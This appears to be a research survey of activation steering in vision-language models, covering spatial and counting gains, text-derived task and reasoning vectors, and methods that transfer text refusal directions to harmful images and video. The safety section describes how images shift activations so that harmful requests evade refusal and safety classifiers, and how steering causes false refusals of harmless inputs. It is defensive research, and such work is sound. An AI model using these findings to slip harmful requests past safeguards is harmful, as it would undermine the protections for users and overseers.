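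The BLINK results deserve little weight. Each question offers two boxes, so guessing gives 50%, and all three models started close to that or below it. PaliGemma2-3B was still below 50% after steering. There were only about 97 test questions, so the gains amount to between two and six more correct answers.

The spatial results on What'sUp are inconsistent. The same vector, at the same layer and strength, raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy by 12.7 points on What'sUp-A but did not improve it on What'sUp-B. Idefics3 improved only on What'sUp-B. What'sUp-A uses the relations "on", "under", "left" and "right", while What'sUp-B has objects in front of or behind each other, and its objects are closer in size. If the vector improved the models' general ability to judge position, we would expect it to help on both. Accuracy for each relation would show whether the gains come from only one or two of them.

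The most striking result is that steering raised Idefics3's accuracy on CLEVR from 59.8% to 94.0%. The steered model couldn't count correctly that often by guessing, so it must be using the image, and it presumably had most of the necessary information before steering. Gan and colleagues suspect that it had a counting ability it wasn't using.

But something seems to have been wrong with the unsteered model, because it did better on Super-CLEVR (66.5%), which is supposed to be harder than CLEVR. All three kinds of vector raised accuracy on CLEVR by 24.7 to 34.2 points, while prompting added 5.3. Perhaps the model was making a consistent error, such as missing one object or answering in the wrong format, that almost any disturbance would correct. A breakdown of the wrong answers would help test this. If most of them were one too low, for example, the vector might have corrected a tendency to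 undercount without improving the model's ability to recognize objects.

### Could the gains be luck?

On CV-Bench, a gain of 7.3 points is 11 answers out of 150. At an accuracy of 76%, the standard error of a single accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{150}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 points. If the steered and unsteered models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 5 points, and a gain of 7.3 would be unconvincing. They answered the same questions, however, which makes the comparison more precise. What matters is how many wrong answers steering repaired and how many right answers it damaged.

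McNemar's test uses exactly these two numbers. It asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each changed answer were equally likely to go either way. A net gain of 11 can come from very different splits:

| Answers repaired | Answers damaged | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 14 | 0.11 |

The preprint doesn't give these counts for CV-Bench, so we can't tell whether the headline gain is strong or weak evidence. *QCVS* (Fu, 2026) does report them for a steering method that uses contrasting images and questions, with repair rates of up to 13.98% and damage as low as 0.41%.

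The search for the best layer and strength used separate questions, but the headline figure is still the best of many test results. Three models, three kinds of vector and three choices of position make 27 results for spatial relations alone. If steering only flipped 15 of the 150 answers at random between right and wrong, the score would typically change by about 4 answers, or 2.6 points, in either direction. The best of 27 independent results would then show a gain of about 5 points. The real results aren't independent, since they share questions and sentences, but the largest gain probably still overstates the true effect.

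Chance would also produce about as many losses as gains, but Gan and colleagues report that steering consistently improved accuracy on CV-Bench. Together, the CV-Bench results make it likely that steering improves accuracy on spatial relations, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. The difference between steering at text positions and at image positions in PaliGemma2-3B is only seven answers and could well be due to chance. The counting gains, which are at most five answers for mean shift, could also be due to chance.

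The evidence is much stronger on What'sUp-A and CLEVR, where Gan and colleagues did run McNemar's test. Mean-shift improved accuracy significantly in five of the six comparisons, each with a p-value below 0.0001. Idefics3 didn't improve on What'sUp-A. On CLEVR, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 29.1 to 39.1 points for Idefics3 and 11.1 to 18.4 for PaliGemma2-3B. For PaliGemma2-10B, the preprint gives a gain of 9.8 points in one place and 12.0 in another, but either would be a clear improvement. Gan and colleagues picked these two datasets because the gains were largest there, but p-values this small would still be significant after correcting for that.

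### Random vectors and blank images

Significance tests show only that accuracy changed, not that the vector's direction mattered. The preprint does not test this with a control vector of the same norm. It compares its vectors only with the unsteered model and with prompting.

Random vectors can raise or lower accuracy. In *MAST*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) injected one into LLaVA-v1.5-7B as a control on CV-Bench. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on counting and 3.8 on judging distance, and fell by 0.2 on spatial relations. The counting gain is close to the 2.7 points that a mean-shift vector gave PaliGemma2-3B. In *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026), a random vector lowered the average score of six models on paired questions about images from 14.7% to 5.9%, while a trained vector raised it to 37.7%. Since the effect varies this much, we can't guess what it would have been in PaliGemma2 or Idefics3.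 A random vector seems unlikely to add 34 points on CLEVR, but that is the result for which a random control would be most useful.

A vector can raise accuracy without helping the model use the image, even when the vector's direction clearly matters. Liao and colleagues showed this with questions about whether one object is above or below another. When they amplified a direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations that distinguishes the two answers, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 79%. Their vector came from image questions, not text, but the result looked just like the gains above.

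Liao and colleagues then replaced every image with a plain gray one and repeated the test. Accuracy without steering was 59.6%, almost the same as with the real images, and amplifying the direction added 19 points, compared with 21 before. The model had not been using the images. It usually answered "above", although "below" was correct in 69% of cases. Even when they gave both answers equal weight, it scored 70% on the gray images, so the questions must contain clues. For instance, a lamp is usually above a rug. Steering helped the model use such clues but did not improve its perception of the images.

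For left and right, by contrast, accuracy fell from 82% to 49% with blank images, so the model did rely on the picture, and steering added only 3 points. The blank-image test can therefore distinguish cases where the model relies on the picture from cases where it doesn't, and it takes almost no effort to run.

This is a serious possibility for Gan and colleagues' results on CV-Bench, since object names can hint at the answer in ordinary photographs. The risk is lower for What'sUp, because its makers photographed the same objects in each arrangement, so knowing how a cup and a plate are usually arranged doesn't help. CLEVR's scenes contain random collections of shapes, so there is little to guess from. The steered models must be using the images to reach the accuracies they do on these two datasets. However, a model that detects the arrangement but answers "on" too often could still become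 more accurate if a vector merely weakened this bias, without any improvement in its vision.

### Tests on other models

Other steering experiments on CV-Bench have been less encouraging. Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of fixed vector on 80% of its questions, a much larger test than 150 questions per task. To make the mean-difference vector, they ran the model on each image question with a correct answer and with an incorrect one, then averaged the differences in activation. The table compares this vector with the random control and with their own method, MAST, which picks a different vector for each question.

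| Percentage correct | LLaVA-v1.5: relations | LLaVA-v1.5: counting | Qwen2-VL: relations | Qwen2-VL: counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.6 | 47.5 | 78.1 | 67.1 |
| Random vector | 59.4 | 49.5 | 77.3 | 66.5 |
| Mean difference | 56.2 | 46.7 | 78.5 | 67.1 |
| MAST | 79.0 | 53.8 | 81.2 | 67.6 |

The mean-difference vector did not help, even though Chen and colleagues tuned its strength. They argue that different questions need different directions, which cancel out when averaged, and that this explains the uneven gains Gan and colleagues reported. Chen and colleagues' measurements support the first claim, since the directions for five groups of spatial-relation questions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.22.

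Their vector differs from a text-derived one, however, so this isn't a failed replication. It pools several tasks and comes from right and wrong answers to image questions, whereas a text-derived vector comes from one concept and contains no answers. A text-derived vector could succeed where theirs failed because it only has to represent the topic of the question. But when Chen and colleagues built vectors for MAST from contrasting instructions, without any answers, the benefit disappeared. Vectors built that way are closer to text-derived ones, so this result is a reason for some doubt.

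*GUI-Primitives* (2026) used a steering vector to help Qwen2.5-VL-7B find items on a screen from descriptions of their position. After a search over layers and strengths, accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.066 after correction for multiple tests). Locating an exact point on a screen is harder than choosing among a few captions, so the vector may have improved how the model processes position, but too little to produce a significant gain.

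The emotion vectors that Xing and colleagues took from text did work in three recent models, but the experiment measured shifts in the answers, not their accuracy.

None of these experiments repeats the original one on a newer model. Doing so would take little compute, since Gan and colleagues needed only one graphics card. One could compute the mean shift from the same 20 sentences in the backbone of Qwen3-VL, inject it only at the image tokens, and test it on all the CV-Bench questions not used in the search. With random vectors and blank images as controls, a gain of even 3 or 4 points would be more informative than the current 7.3-point gain.

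## Do task and reasoning vectors taken from text work on image questions?

Vectors taken from text can make a VLM perform a task on an image, at least when the task is simple. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) took a vector from text examples such as "Greece: Athens" and used it to make VLMs name a country's capital when shown only its flag. The evidence that text-derived vectors improve multi-step reasoning about images is weaker. The average gains range from about one to four percentage points, and their cause is not always clear.

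### A few examples in one activation

A language model given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" can infer from the two examples that it should name a colour. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) showed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a single activation can replace such examples. They ran a similar prompt with an unrelated last word, such as "Plum", and saved the activation at the final arrow from a layer partway through the network. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the activation at the arrow with the saved one, which they call a task vector.

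Across 18 tasks, this kept 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor vector, they reached only 10–20%. A task vector can also override examples in the prompt. When the prompt showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from examples of capitalising letters, the model capitalised correctly 77% of the time. All the tasks were simple, with one-token answers.

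### From text examples to a flag

Luo and colleagues used six tasks: naming a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and a food's colour or flavour. Each test had four steps:

1. Give the VLM five text examples, such as "Q: Greece A: Athens", and a sixth question without its answer. Save the activation at the colon where the answer should begin.
2. In a new run, give the model only an image, such as a flag, followed by the same punctuation. Nothing in this prompt indicates the task.
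3. At the same layer, replace the activation at the colon with the saved one. This is called patching.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and count the answer as correct if its first token matches the label exactly.

They chose one layer per model using 30 queries per task and tested it on 100 others. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks, in percent. LLaVA-v1.5 can't learn from image examples, so it has no results for them.

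| What the model gets besides the image query | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Vector from text examples | 32 | 31 | 51 |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18 | 43 |
| Vector from image examples | – | 20 | 31 |

The text-derived vectors work in all three models, which all scored above the 14% they would get by always giving the most common answer. But in LLaVA-v1.5, the vectors did no better than always giving the most common answer on the tasks about animals' young and food flavours.

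The text-derived vectors also beat image-derived ones, with a recovery of roughly 160% in both models that allow the comparison. As with the unified models earlier, much of this reflects weak image-derived vectors. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples give noisier vectors because the model has to recognise each flag or animal before it can infer the task. The text-derived vectors' advantage over image examples in the prompt is less general. In Idefics2, it comes entirely from the task on words for young animals, where the vector scored 62% and the prompt 12%. On the other five tasks, the vector averaged 48% and the prompt 49%.

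Some of the remaining errors may occur because the model doesn't recognise the flag, rather than because the vector fails to transfer. When Luo and colleagues applied the capital-city vector to the written name of a country, LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 were both right 97% of the time. With flags, they were right 31% and 61% of the time, respectively.

### Why one vector beat the full examples

Surprisingly, a vector works better than the examples it came from. When the models were given those examples in the prompt, they often described the picture instead of continuing the pattern. Patching in the vector forces them to use the task information. The prompt's format doesn't explain the difference, since Idefics2 did no better with text examples in its own recommended format (15%, against 54% for patching).

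The gap was much smaller when the text examples resembled the images. In a second test, Luo and colleagues used three questions about photographs, such as what colour a man's shirt was, and wrote the examples as detailed descriptions of pictures. Idefics2 scored 63% with the examples in the prompt and 69% with the vector. These VLMs are also old, and newer ones may be better at applying a pattern from text examples to images. Patching might therefore have little practical advantage today, but this wouldn't change the finding that the vector transfers.

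### Vectors from the backbone

Luo and colleagues also took task vectors from the text-only backbones of two of the models, Vicuna for LLaVA-v1.5 and Mistral for Idefics2. When patched into the VLMs, these vectors scored 37% on image queries in LLaVA-v1.5 and 52% in Idefics2, slightly better than the 32% and 51% from the VLMs' own text-derived vectors. Even after vision-language training, the later layers could evidently still use a task vector from a model that had never processed an image.

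For the same text examples, the backbone's vector and the VLM's had a cosine similarity of 0.95 in LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.89 in Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. This shows how little the training changed the processing of text, but not whether text and images produce similar vectors.

Text-derived task vectors also worked in Mantis-Fuyu, which comes from a model trained on text and images together from the start, so a shared backbone isn't necessary.

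### An instruction about the image

A "happy" vector represents a property of the picture, and it can change the answer just by making one word more likely. A capital-city vector has to produce "Athens" for one flag and "Rome" for another, so boosting a single word isn't enough. The model has to identify the country from the image and apply the task the vector supplies.

The vector might still work by making the names of all capitals more likely, while the image determines which one the model picks. Todd, Li and colleagues tested a similar idea in text-only models in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). Their task vectors often encoded the set of possible answers, but this information alone wasn't enough to reproduce the vectors' effect.

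Vectors taken from written instructions provide more direct evidence. Luo and colleagues took vectors from phrases such as "The capital city of the country:" and found that they worked about as well as vectors from five examples, if capitalisation was ignored. They then gave Idefics2 an image with one question and patched in the vector for a different question. The model's response addressed the patched question 36% of the time, compared with 9% when they put that question in the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a conversation. For creative requests, such as inventing a book title to match the image, the figures were 65% and 6%. GPT-4o classified the responses by which question they addressed, not by whether they were correct.

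### Replacing an activation or adding to it

The earlier experiments added a vector to an activation. Patching replaces the activation, which discards what the model had computed at that position. This does little harm at the colon, because later layers can still attend to the image tokens. At an image token, it would remove information about part of the image. Patching also has no strength to adjust and no opposite direction to test.

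The saved activation contains everything the model computed at the colon, including the format of the examples and features common to all prompts. A mean difference would mostly remove these. This extra information matters when the vector is added instead of patched. Todd and colleagues averaged the activations at the end of prompts with worked examples and added the result to GPT-J, a text-only model, as it answered without examples. Accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 9.5%. They then built a cleaner vector from the outputs of the ten attention heads (separate units within the attention step) that carry the task. Adding this vector raised accuracy to 57.5%.

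The success of patching therefore doesn't show that a text-derived direction would work when added to image tokens. Luo and colleagues tested transfer at the colon, which is a text token in both runs, so the vector was never inserted at an image token. In a middle layer of Idefics2, the image and text inputs formed separate groups, but activations at the colon mostly grouped by task, whether the input was an image or text.

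### Moving step-by-step reasoning into a VLM

In *L2V-CoT*, Zhan, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer a more general behavior, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. Their method adds a contrastive vector, so it is closer to ordinary steering than to patching.

The reasoning vector comes from 400 text questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a step-by-step answer and a direct one. Both kinds of answer were run through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a text-only reasoning model. The vector is the average difference between their activations at the last token, and it points from direct answers to step-by-step ones.

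This model is not the backbone of any of the VLMs they steered, and its residual stream can have a different width, so they can't simply add the vector. Zhan and colleagues treat the vector's numbers as successive samples of a signal. They use a Fourier transform to split the signal into slow and fast waves and keep only the slow ones. They then rebuild the signal with as many numbers as the VLM needs and scale the result to the original vector's magnitude. For example, (3, 1, 3, 1) is a constant 2 plus a fast wave that alternates between 1 and −1. Removing the fast wave leaves (2, 2, 2, 2), which is easy to stretch to six numbers.

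They then add the new vector $\tilde v$ at one layer of the VLM and scale the result back to the activation's original length:

$$\hat h = h + \alpha \tilde v, \qquad h' = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert \hat h \rVert}\,\hat h$$

The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, most of them about mathematical problems with diagrams or charts. The fine-tuned models were trained on the same text examples that the vector was taken from.

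| VLM | Unsteered | Fine-tuned | L2V-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 27.0 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 39.8 | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Idefics2-8B | 32.0 | 34.2 | 35.2 |

The average gain is 3.7 points, and the largest is 8.6, for Qwen2-VL on the MathVerse benchmark. The unsteered models were also prompted to answer step by step, so the vector adds something beyond that prompt. However, the layer and strength differ between benchmarks, and in MathVerse between categories of question, so the gains are probably larger than a single fixed setting would give.

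### Is it really the reasoning that transfers?

The filter has a theoretical problem because the order of the numbers in a residual stream is arbitrary. Shuffling them and rearranging all the model's weights to match would not change the model's behavior, but it would completely change the slow and fast waves. There is also no reason to expect two separately trained models to have related features in the same places, so it is unclear why the slow waves of one model's vector should mean anything in another.

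Several comparisons suggest that the choice of vector matters. When Zhan and colleagues replaced their resampling with simple interpolation, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on MathVista, another of the benchmarks, fell to 49.5%, well below the unsteered 60.5%. Not every disturbance helps, then. The full method reached 64.2%, and a vector from the VLM's own activations reached 61.4%. Larger source models also gave larger gains in all three VLMs tested. But Zhan and colleagues report no random-vector control. A good control would shuffle the numbers in the source vector before filtering it. If the shuffled vector worked as well, the gains could not come from a match between the two models' reasoning directions.

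The three printed examples are also a reason for caution. The steered model writes longer answers, but in two of the examples its reasoning contradicts its correct final choice. In one, it argues that gas sample A is hotter and then selects B. In the other, it calculates the distance from a circle's centre to a chord as 9.43, although the radius is 5, and then selects 3.

In *Viscot-steer*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran L2V-CoT on five VLMs as a baseline for their own method. Accuracy rose on MathVista in all five but fell on MathVerse in four. They took the vector from another VLM, so this doesn't replicate the transfer from text. When they tested their own method with the frequency resampling replaced by a mapping fitted to paired activations from the two models, accuracy was identical to two decimal places. Either the two mappings produce similar vectors, or the exact direction matters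 less than the theory suggests.

### A simpler transfer, with smaller gains

*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) takes the vector from the VLM's own backbone, which avoids the problem of matching widths. Its method, LIFT, runs each text question and its correct answer through the backbone twice, once with the written reasoning in between and once without, and averages the difference at the answer's tokens. Because the answer is the same both times, the vector can't just encode a difference between answers.

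The vectors for MathVista and MathVision came from school math problems in text, and those for ScienceQA came from commonsense questions in text. The last column is for vectors taken from the finished VLM with the same kind of text data.

| VLM and benchmark | Unsteered | Backbone vector | VLM's own text vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVista | 68.5 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVision | 25.0 | 26.6 | 25.7 |
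| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScienceQA | 87.8 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MathVista | 62.8 | 64.0 | 63.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MathVision | 22.7 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, ScienceQA | 96.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 |

The backbone vectors helped in all six cases, but by only about one point on average, and some of these gains are small enough to be due to chance. A further experiment, in which the researchers trained the injected vectors while keeping the VLM frozen, makes it more likely that the vectors' direction matters. Training from the backbone vectors raised average accuracy over six benchmarks, three of them text-only, by 2.5 points in Qwen2.5-VL and 1.6 in InternVL2.5, compared with only 0.1 and 0.5 when training started from random vectors.

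LIFT changes only the activations at language tokens and, according to the paper, can't directly correct perception errors. If the model misreads a number in a chart, it will usually reach a wrong answer even if its reasoning improves.

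## Do refusal directions found in text work on harmful images?

Adding a refusal direction taken from text makes VLMs refuse many more harmful images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) found this in all five VLMs in its main experiments, without using any harmful images to build the vector. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, refused 78.5% of harmful images with the method and 14.2% without it. It is harder to keep the models from also refusing harmless images.

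### What the direction represents

The refusal direction is a difference of means, like most of the steering vectors above. It is the mean activation on harmful text requests minus the mean on harmless ones, usually at the last token before the answer begins. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 requests in each group. D'Incà and colleagues start with 100 in each, then keep only the harmful requests that the model refuses and the harmless ones that it answers.

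A vector built this way mixes the topic of the request with the decision to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. Separating topic from refusal matters because models can encode harmfulness and refusal separately, as *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

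For the same reason, causing refusal by adding the direction doesn't show that harmful images activate it by themselves. The added direction could cause refusal even if the model didn't detect the harm in an image. To find out whether images activate the direction, we have to look at what the model does when nothing is added.

### Do harmful images activate the direction unaided?

Harmful images alone rarely make a model refuse. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten VLMs, and nine refused less than 26% of the time when a harmful image came with a harmless question. Images of harmful text drew more refusals, between 10% and 60%, probably because the models could read the words.

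These figures may overstate the problem, because answering a harmless question about a harmful image isn't always a mistake. D'Incà and colleagues made a stricter comparison by pairing the same harmful images with two kinds of request, and found that most of the refusals depended on the text. Their five models refused 77% to 97% of the openly harmful requests, but 17% to 65% of the neutrally worded ones, where the harm was only in the image.

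Part of the reason is that adding an image moves the model's activations towards those of safe requests. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time when a caption replaced the image, but only about 65% of the time with the image itself. A classifier trained on the text versions labelled about 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe. Even a blank image moved activations towards the safe side.

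D'Incà and colleagues found the opposite shift in Gemma3-4B, where harmful and harmless images both lay towards the refusal side. The effect of images on behaviour also varies between models. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching a blank image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from 12% to 63%. We therefore can't assume that adding an image weakens refusal.

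Both shifts can hide the same signal. Suppose harmless text requests average 2 along the refusal direction and harmful ones average 8, so a boundary at 5 separates them. In one model, harmless images are at 9 and harmful ones at 12, so all of them look harmful. In another, they are at 1 and 4, so all of them look safe. If neutral images are at 10 in the first model and 2 in the second, subtracting those values puts harmless images at −1 and harmful ones at 2 in both models, so a boundary at zero separates them.

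However, harmful and harmless images are still only 3 apart, compared with 6 for harmful and harmless text. Subtracting a constant can correct a shift, but it can't by itself widen that gap because it moves every image by the same amount.

### Two earlier corrections

*VLM-Guard* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took a safety direction from the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 64 pairs of harmful and harmless "how to" questions. If an input falls on the harmful side of this direction, the method strengthens that part of the activation. Unsafe answers fell from 34% to 6% for harmful requests with a blank image, and from 72% to 6% for requests that made sense only with the image.

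A written safety reminder did nearly as well on the requests that needed the image (10% unsafe answers) but hardly helped with the blank image (32%). The larger weakness is that Liu and colleagues measured answer quality only by how predictable the text was to another language model. They didn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have done very well in this evaluation.

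Zou and colleagues proposed ShiftDC, which corrects the shift separately for each image. The VLM first writes a caption, then processes the request with the caption in place of the image. ShiftDC compares the two activations and removes the part of their difference that lies along the safety direction $s$:

$$h' = h_{\text{image}} - \frac{(h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{caption}})\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s$$

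Taking the dot product of both sides with $s$ gives $h' \cdot s = h_{\text{caption}} \cdot s$, so the corrected activation has the same position along the safety direction as the caption's activation. If the caption leaves out the harmful detail, the correction can't recover it. Success with this method therefore shows that text activates the direction, but it doesn't show whether images do.

On requests whose images contained both pictures and written text, ShiftDC reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 70.5% to 43.6%. The remaining rate is high partly because the model's own safety training is weak, since it gave unsafe answers to 49.2% of the text versions. General ability hardly changed, with the MM-Vet benchmark score falling from 30.5 to 30.4. The main drawback is that the method needs two extra passes through the model, one of which generates the caption.

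### How MARS steers images and video

D'Incà and colleagues call their method Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). It needs no captions and no harmful images. They run randomly coloured images through the VLM and average the activations to get $\mu_{\text{neutral}}$, then subtract this average from the activation of each new input:

$$h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neutral}}$$

MARS adds a vector in the refusal direction only if $h_c$ has a positive component in that direction. The vector's length is the distance between $h_c$ and the nearer of two text averages, one for refused requests and one for accepted requests. MARS also uses text data to choose the layer.

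MARS scales the vector in a way that cancels out the size of the positive component, so only its sign matters. An image barely on the refusal side gets a full push, as a clearly harmful one does, so small errors in the centring can cause false refusals.

In the main test, the models had to describe about 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. The table gives the percentage of images refused and includes results for a version of MARS without the centring step.

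| Model | Unsteered: safe | Unsteered: unsafe | No centring: safe | No centring: unsafe | MARS: safe | MARS: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.1 | 18.2 | 4.0 | 26.4 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 7.3 | 68.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5 | 11.2 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 10.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 97.9 | 2.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 22.9 | 5.3 | 66.4 | 0.6 | 51.1 |

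Without centring, Molmo2 refused almost every image, safe or not. This is clear evidence that adding the text-derived direction causes refusal, but the method also needs to distinguish unsafe images from safe ones. With centring, all five models refused far more unsafe images than safe ones. The centred activations must therefore contain some information about harm, though it was usually too weak to cause refusal on its own.

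Centring doesn't help every model distinguish unsafe inputs from safe ones. In Qwen3-VL, the gap between refusal rates on unsafe and safe inputs was 83 points without centring and 76 with it. In Qwen3.5, the gap was 61 points without centring and 51 with it. Centring reduced false refusals in both models, but it reduced correct refusals by more.

Text-derived steering doesn't always work, either. AdaSteer, a method designed for text models, raised refusals of the unsafe images by at most 4.4 points in the same five models.

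MARS also raised refusals on a benchmark that pairs harmful videos with harmless-sounding requests. The refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5 and from 28.8% to about 69% in Molmo2, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. D'Incà and colleagues report no refusal rates for harmless videos, so we don't know how often the steered models refuse those too.

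An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so one that apologised and then complied could also count. On harmful images with neutral wording, InternVL3.5 with MARS refused 88.3% of the time, but Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged only 79.8% of its answers safe. Some of the gap may be Llama Guard's error, since it couldn't see the images. For the other four models, the share of answers judged safe was higher than the refusal rate.

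MARS also helped a model with weak safety training. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text requests used to build the direction, but the resulting vector still raised its refusals of unsafe images by 28.1 points.

### Drift and the loss of separation

In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that images shift activations sideways as well as along the refusal direction, and that the sideways shift makes the refusal direction less useful.

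To measure it, Guo and colleagues used 472 harmful requests in text and other formats, including images and audio. They averaged the change in activation from the text version to the others, then removed any part of that average along the refusal direction. The remainder is the drift direction $g$, which is perpendicular to the refusal direction.

They then compared harmful inputs that the model refused with harmful inputs that it answered. They measured the separation with the silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the two groups are farther apart relative to their spread. In all three models, the groups overlapped more along the refusal direction as drift increased, and unsafe answers became more common. The direction therefore predicts refusal less well under drift. This doesn't directly show that harmful and harmless inputs become harder to tell apart, because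 the comparison included only harmful ones.

Guo and colleagues tested whether drift causes the problem by subtracting some of it:

$$h' = h - \lambda g$$

Since $g$ is perpendicular to the refusal direction, applying it at a layer doesn't move that layer's activations towards refusal. But activations in later layers did move towards refusal, much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. If the explanation is right, the model already had the information it needed to refuse, but drift kept it from using it. This would be better evidence that images can activate the refusal direction on their own than any result from adding the direction itself.

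A matched-norm control would make the case stronger, but Guo and colleagues report none. They also estimate the drift only from harmful requests, so $g$ might contain something that later layers convert into refusal. However, the weak response to harmless inputs makes a general push towards refusal less likely.

Subtracting too much drift reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks, so the full method, ReGap, adjusts the amount for each input. It makes a small trial correction, measures how far the later activations move towards refusal, and applies a larger correction to inputs whose activations move far. The table compares ReGap with adding the text-derived refusal direction. Unsafe answers are shown as a percentage of the harmful image requests that the model understood, and accuracy is measured on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with images.

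| Model | Unsafe: unsteered | Unsafe: refusal added | Unsafe: ReGap | Accuracy: unsteered | Accuracy: refusal added | Accuracy: ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 | 3.5 | 17.1 | 25.0 | 9.2 | 25.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 | 6.5 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 16.2 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 25.6 | 50.6 |

Adding the refusal direction was more effective against harmful requests in two of the models, but it cut accuracy by about half or more in all three. ReGap kept accuracy intact and did better than ShiftDC, which lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy to 40.4% in the same experiments.

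ReGap transferred less reliably to MM-SafetyBench, a separate collection of harmful image requests. Unsafe answers fell from 76.8% to 14.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni but only from 69.8% to 65.4% in MiniCPM-o. Unlike MARS, ReGap needs harmful requests in several formats to estimate the drift. The trial correction also takes time, and average response time rose by 26% in Qwen2.5-Omni.

### A shorter refusal vector

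In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured the loss of separation between harmful and harmless requests. They wrote the same requests in several formats and computed a refusal vector for each format in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

When an image contained the whole request as printed words, its refusal vector had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the text vector and was 95% as long. When the request was split between text and another format, such as an image, the similarity fell to between 0.73 and 0.86, and the length to between 45% and 72% of the text vector's. Wang and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in refusal strength to length and 10% to direction.

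The separation along the text direction, as a fraction of what text gives, is the vector's relative length times its cosine with the text direction. A vector with 60% of the length and a cosine of 0.8 gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or about half the separation. The direction is still recognisable but separates the groups less, which fits the account of Guo and colleagues, though the two measurements differ. A shorter vector doesn't necessarily mean more overlap, because the spread within each group could shrink too.

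If the signal is too weak, adding a little of the text vector should help. Wang and colleagues did this at three middle layers for requests divided between text and an image:

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 88.8 |
| 0.02 | 91.9 | 88.8 |
| 0.05 | 97.5 | 74.8 |
| 0.10 | 99.8 | 32.4 |

At the smallest strength, the text vector raised refusals of harmful requests by 13 points with no measured side effects. At five times that strength, the model rejected two-thirds of the harmless requests. A direction computed from all the formats gave almost the same results at the smallest strength (91.0% and 89.0%), so the text vector was close to the best shared direction.

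### How serious are the false refusals?

With MARS, models refused between 0.6% and 10.3% of safe images, compared with at most 0.5% without steering. Even a low rate can produce many wrong refusals, because most images that people send to a model are harmless. If one image in a thousand were harmful, InternVL3.5 with MARS would refuse about 103 harmless images for every harmful one it received, and would still fail to refuse 30% of the harmful ones. Qwen3.5 with MARS would refuse about six harmless images for every harmful one it received.

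Qwen3.5 almost never refused to describe ordinary photographs when steered with MARS, but its accuracy on MMMU, an easier version of the exam benchmark above, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The other four models lost no accuracy. D'Incà and colleagues attribute Qwen3.5's drop to false refusals. If they are right, a low refusal rate on ordinary photographs doesn't rule out many false refusals on other harmless questions.

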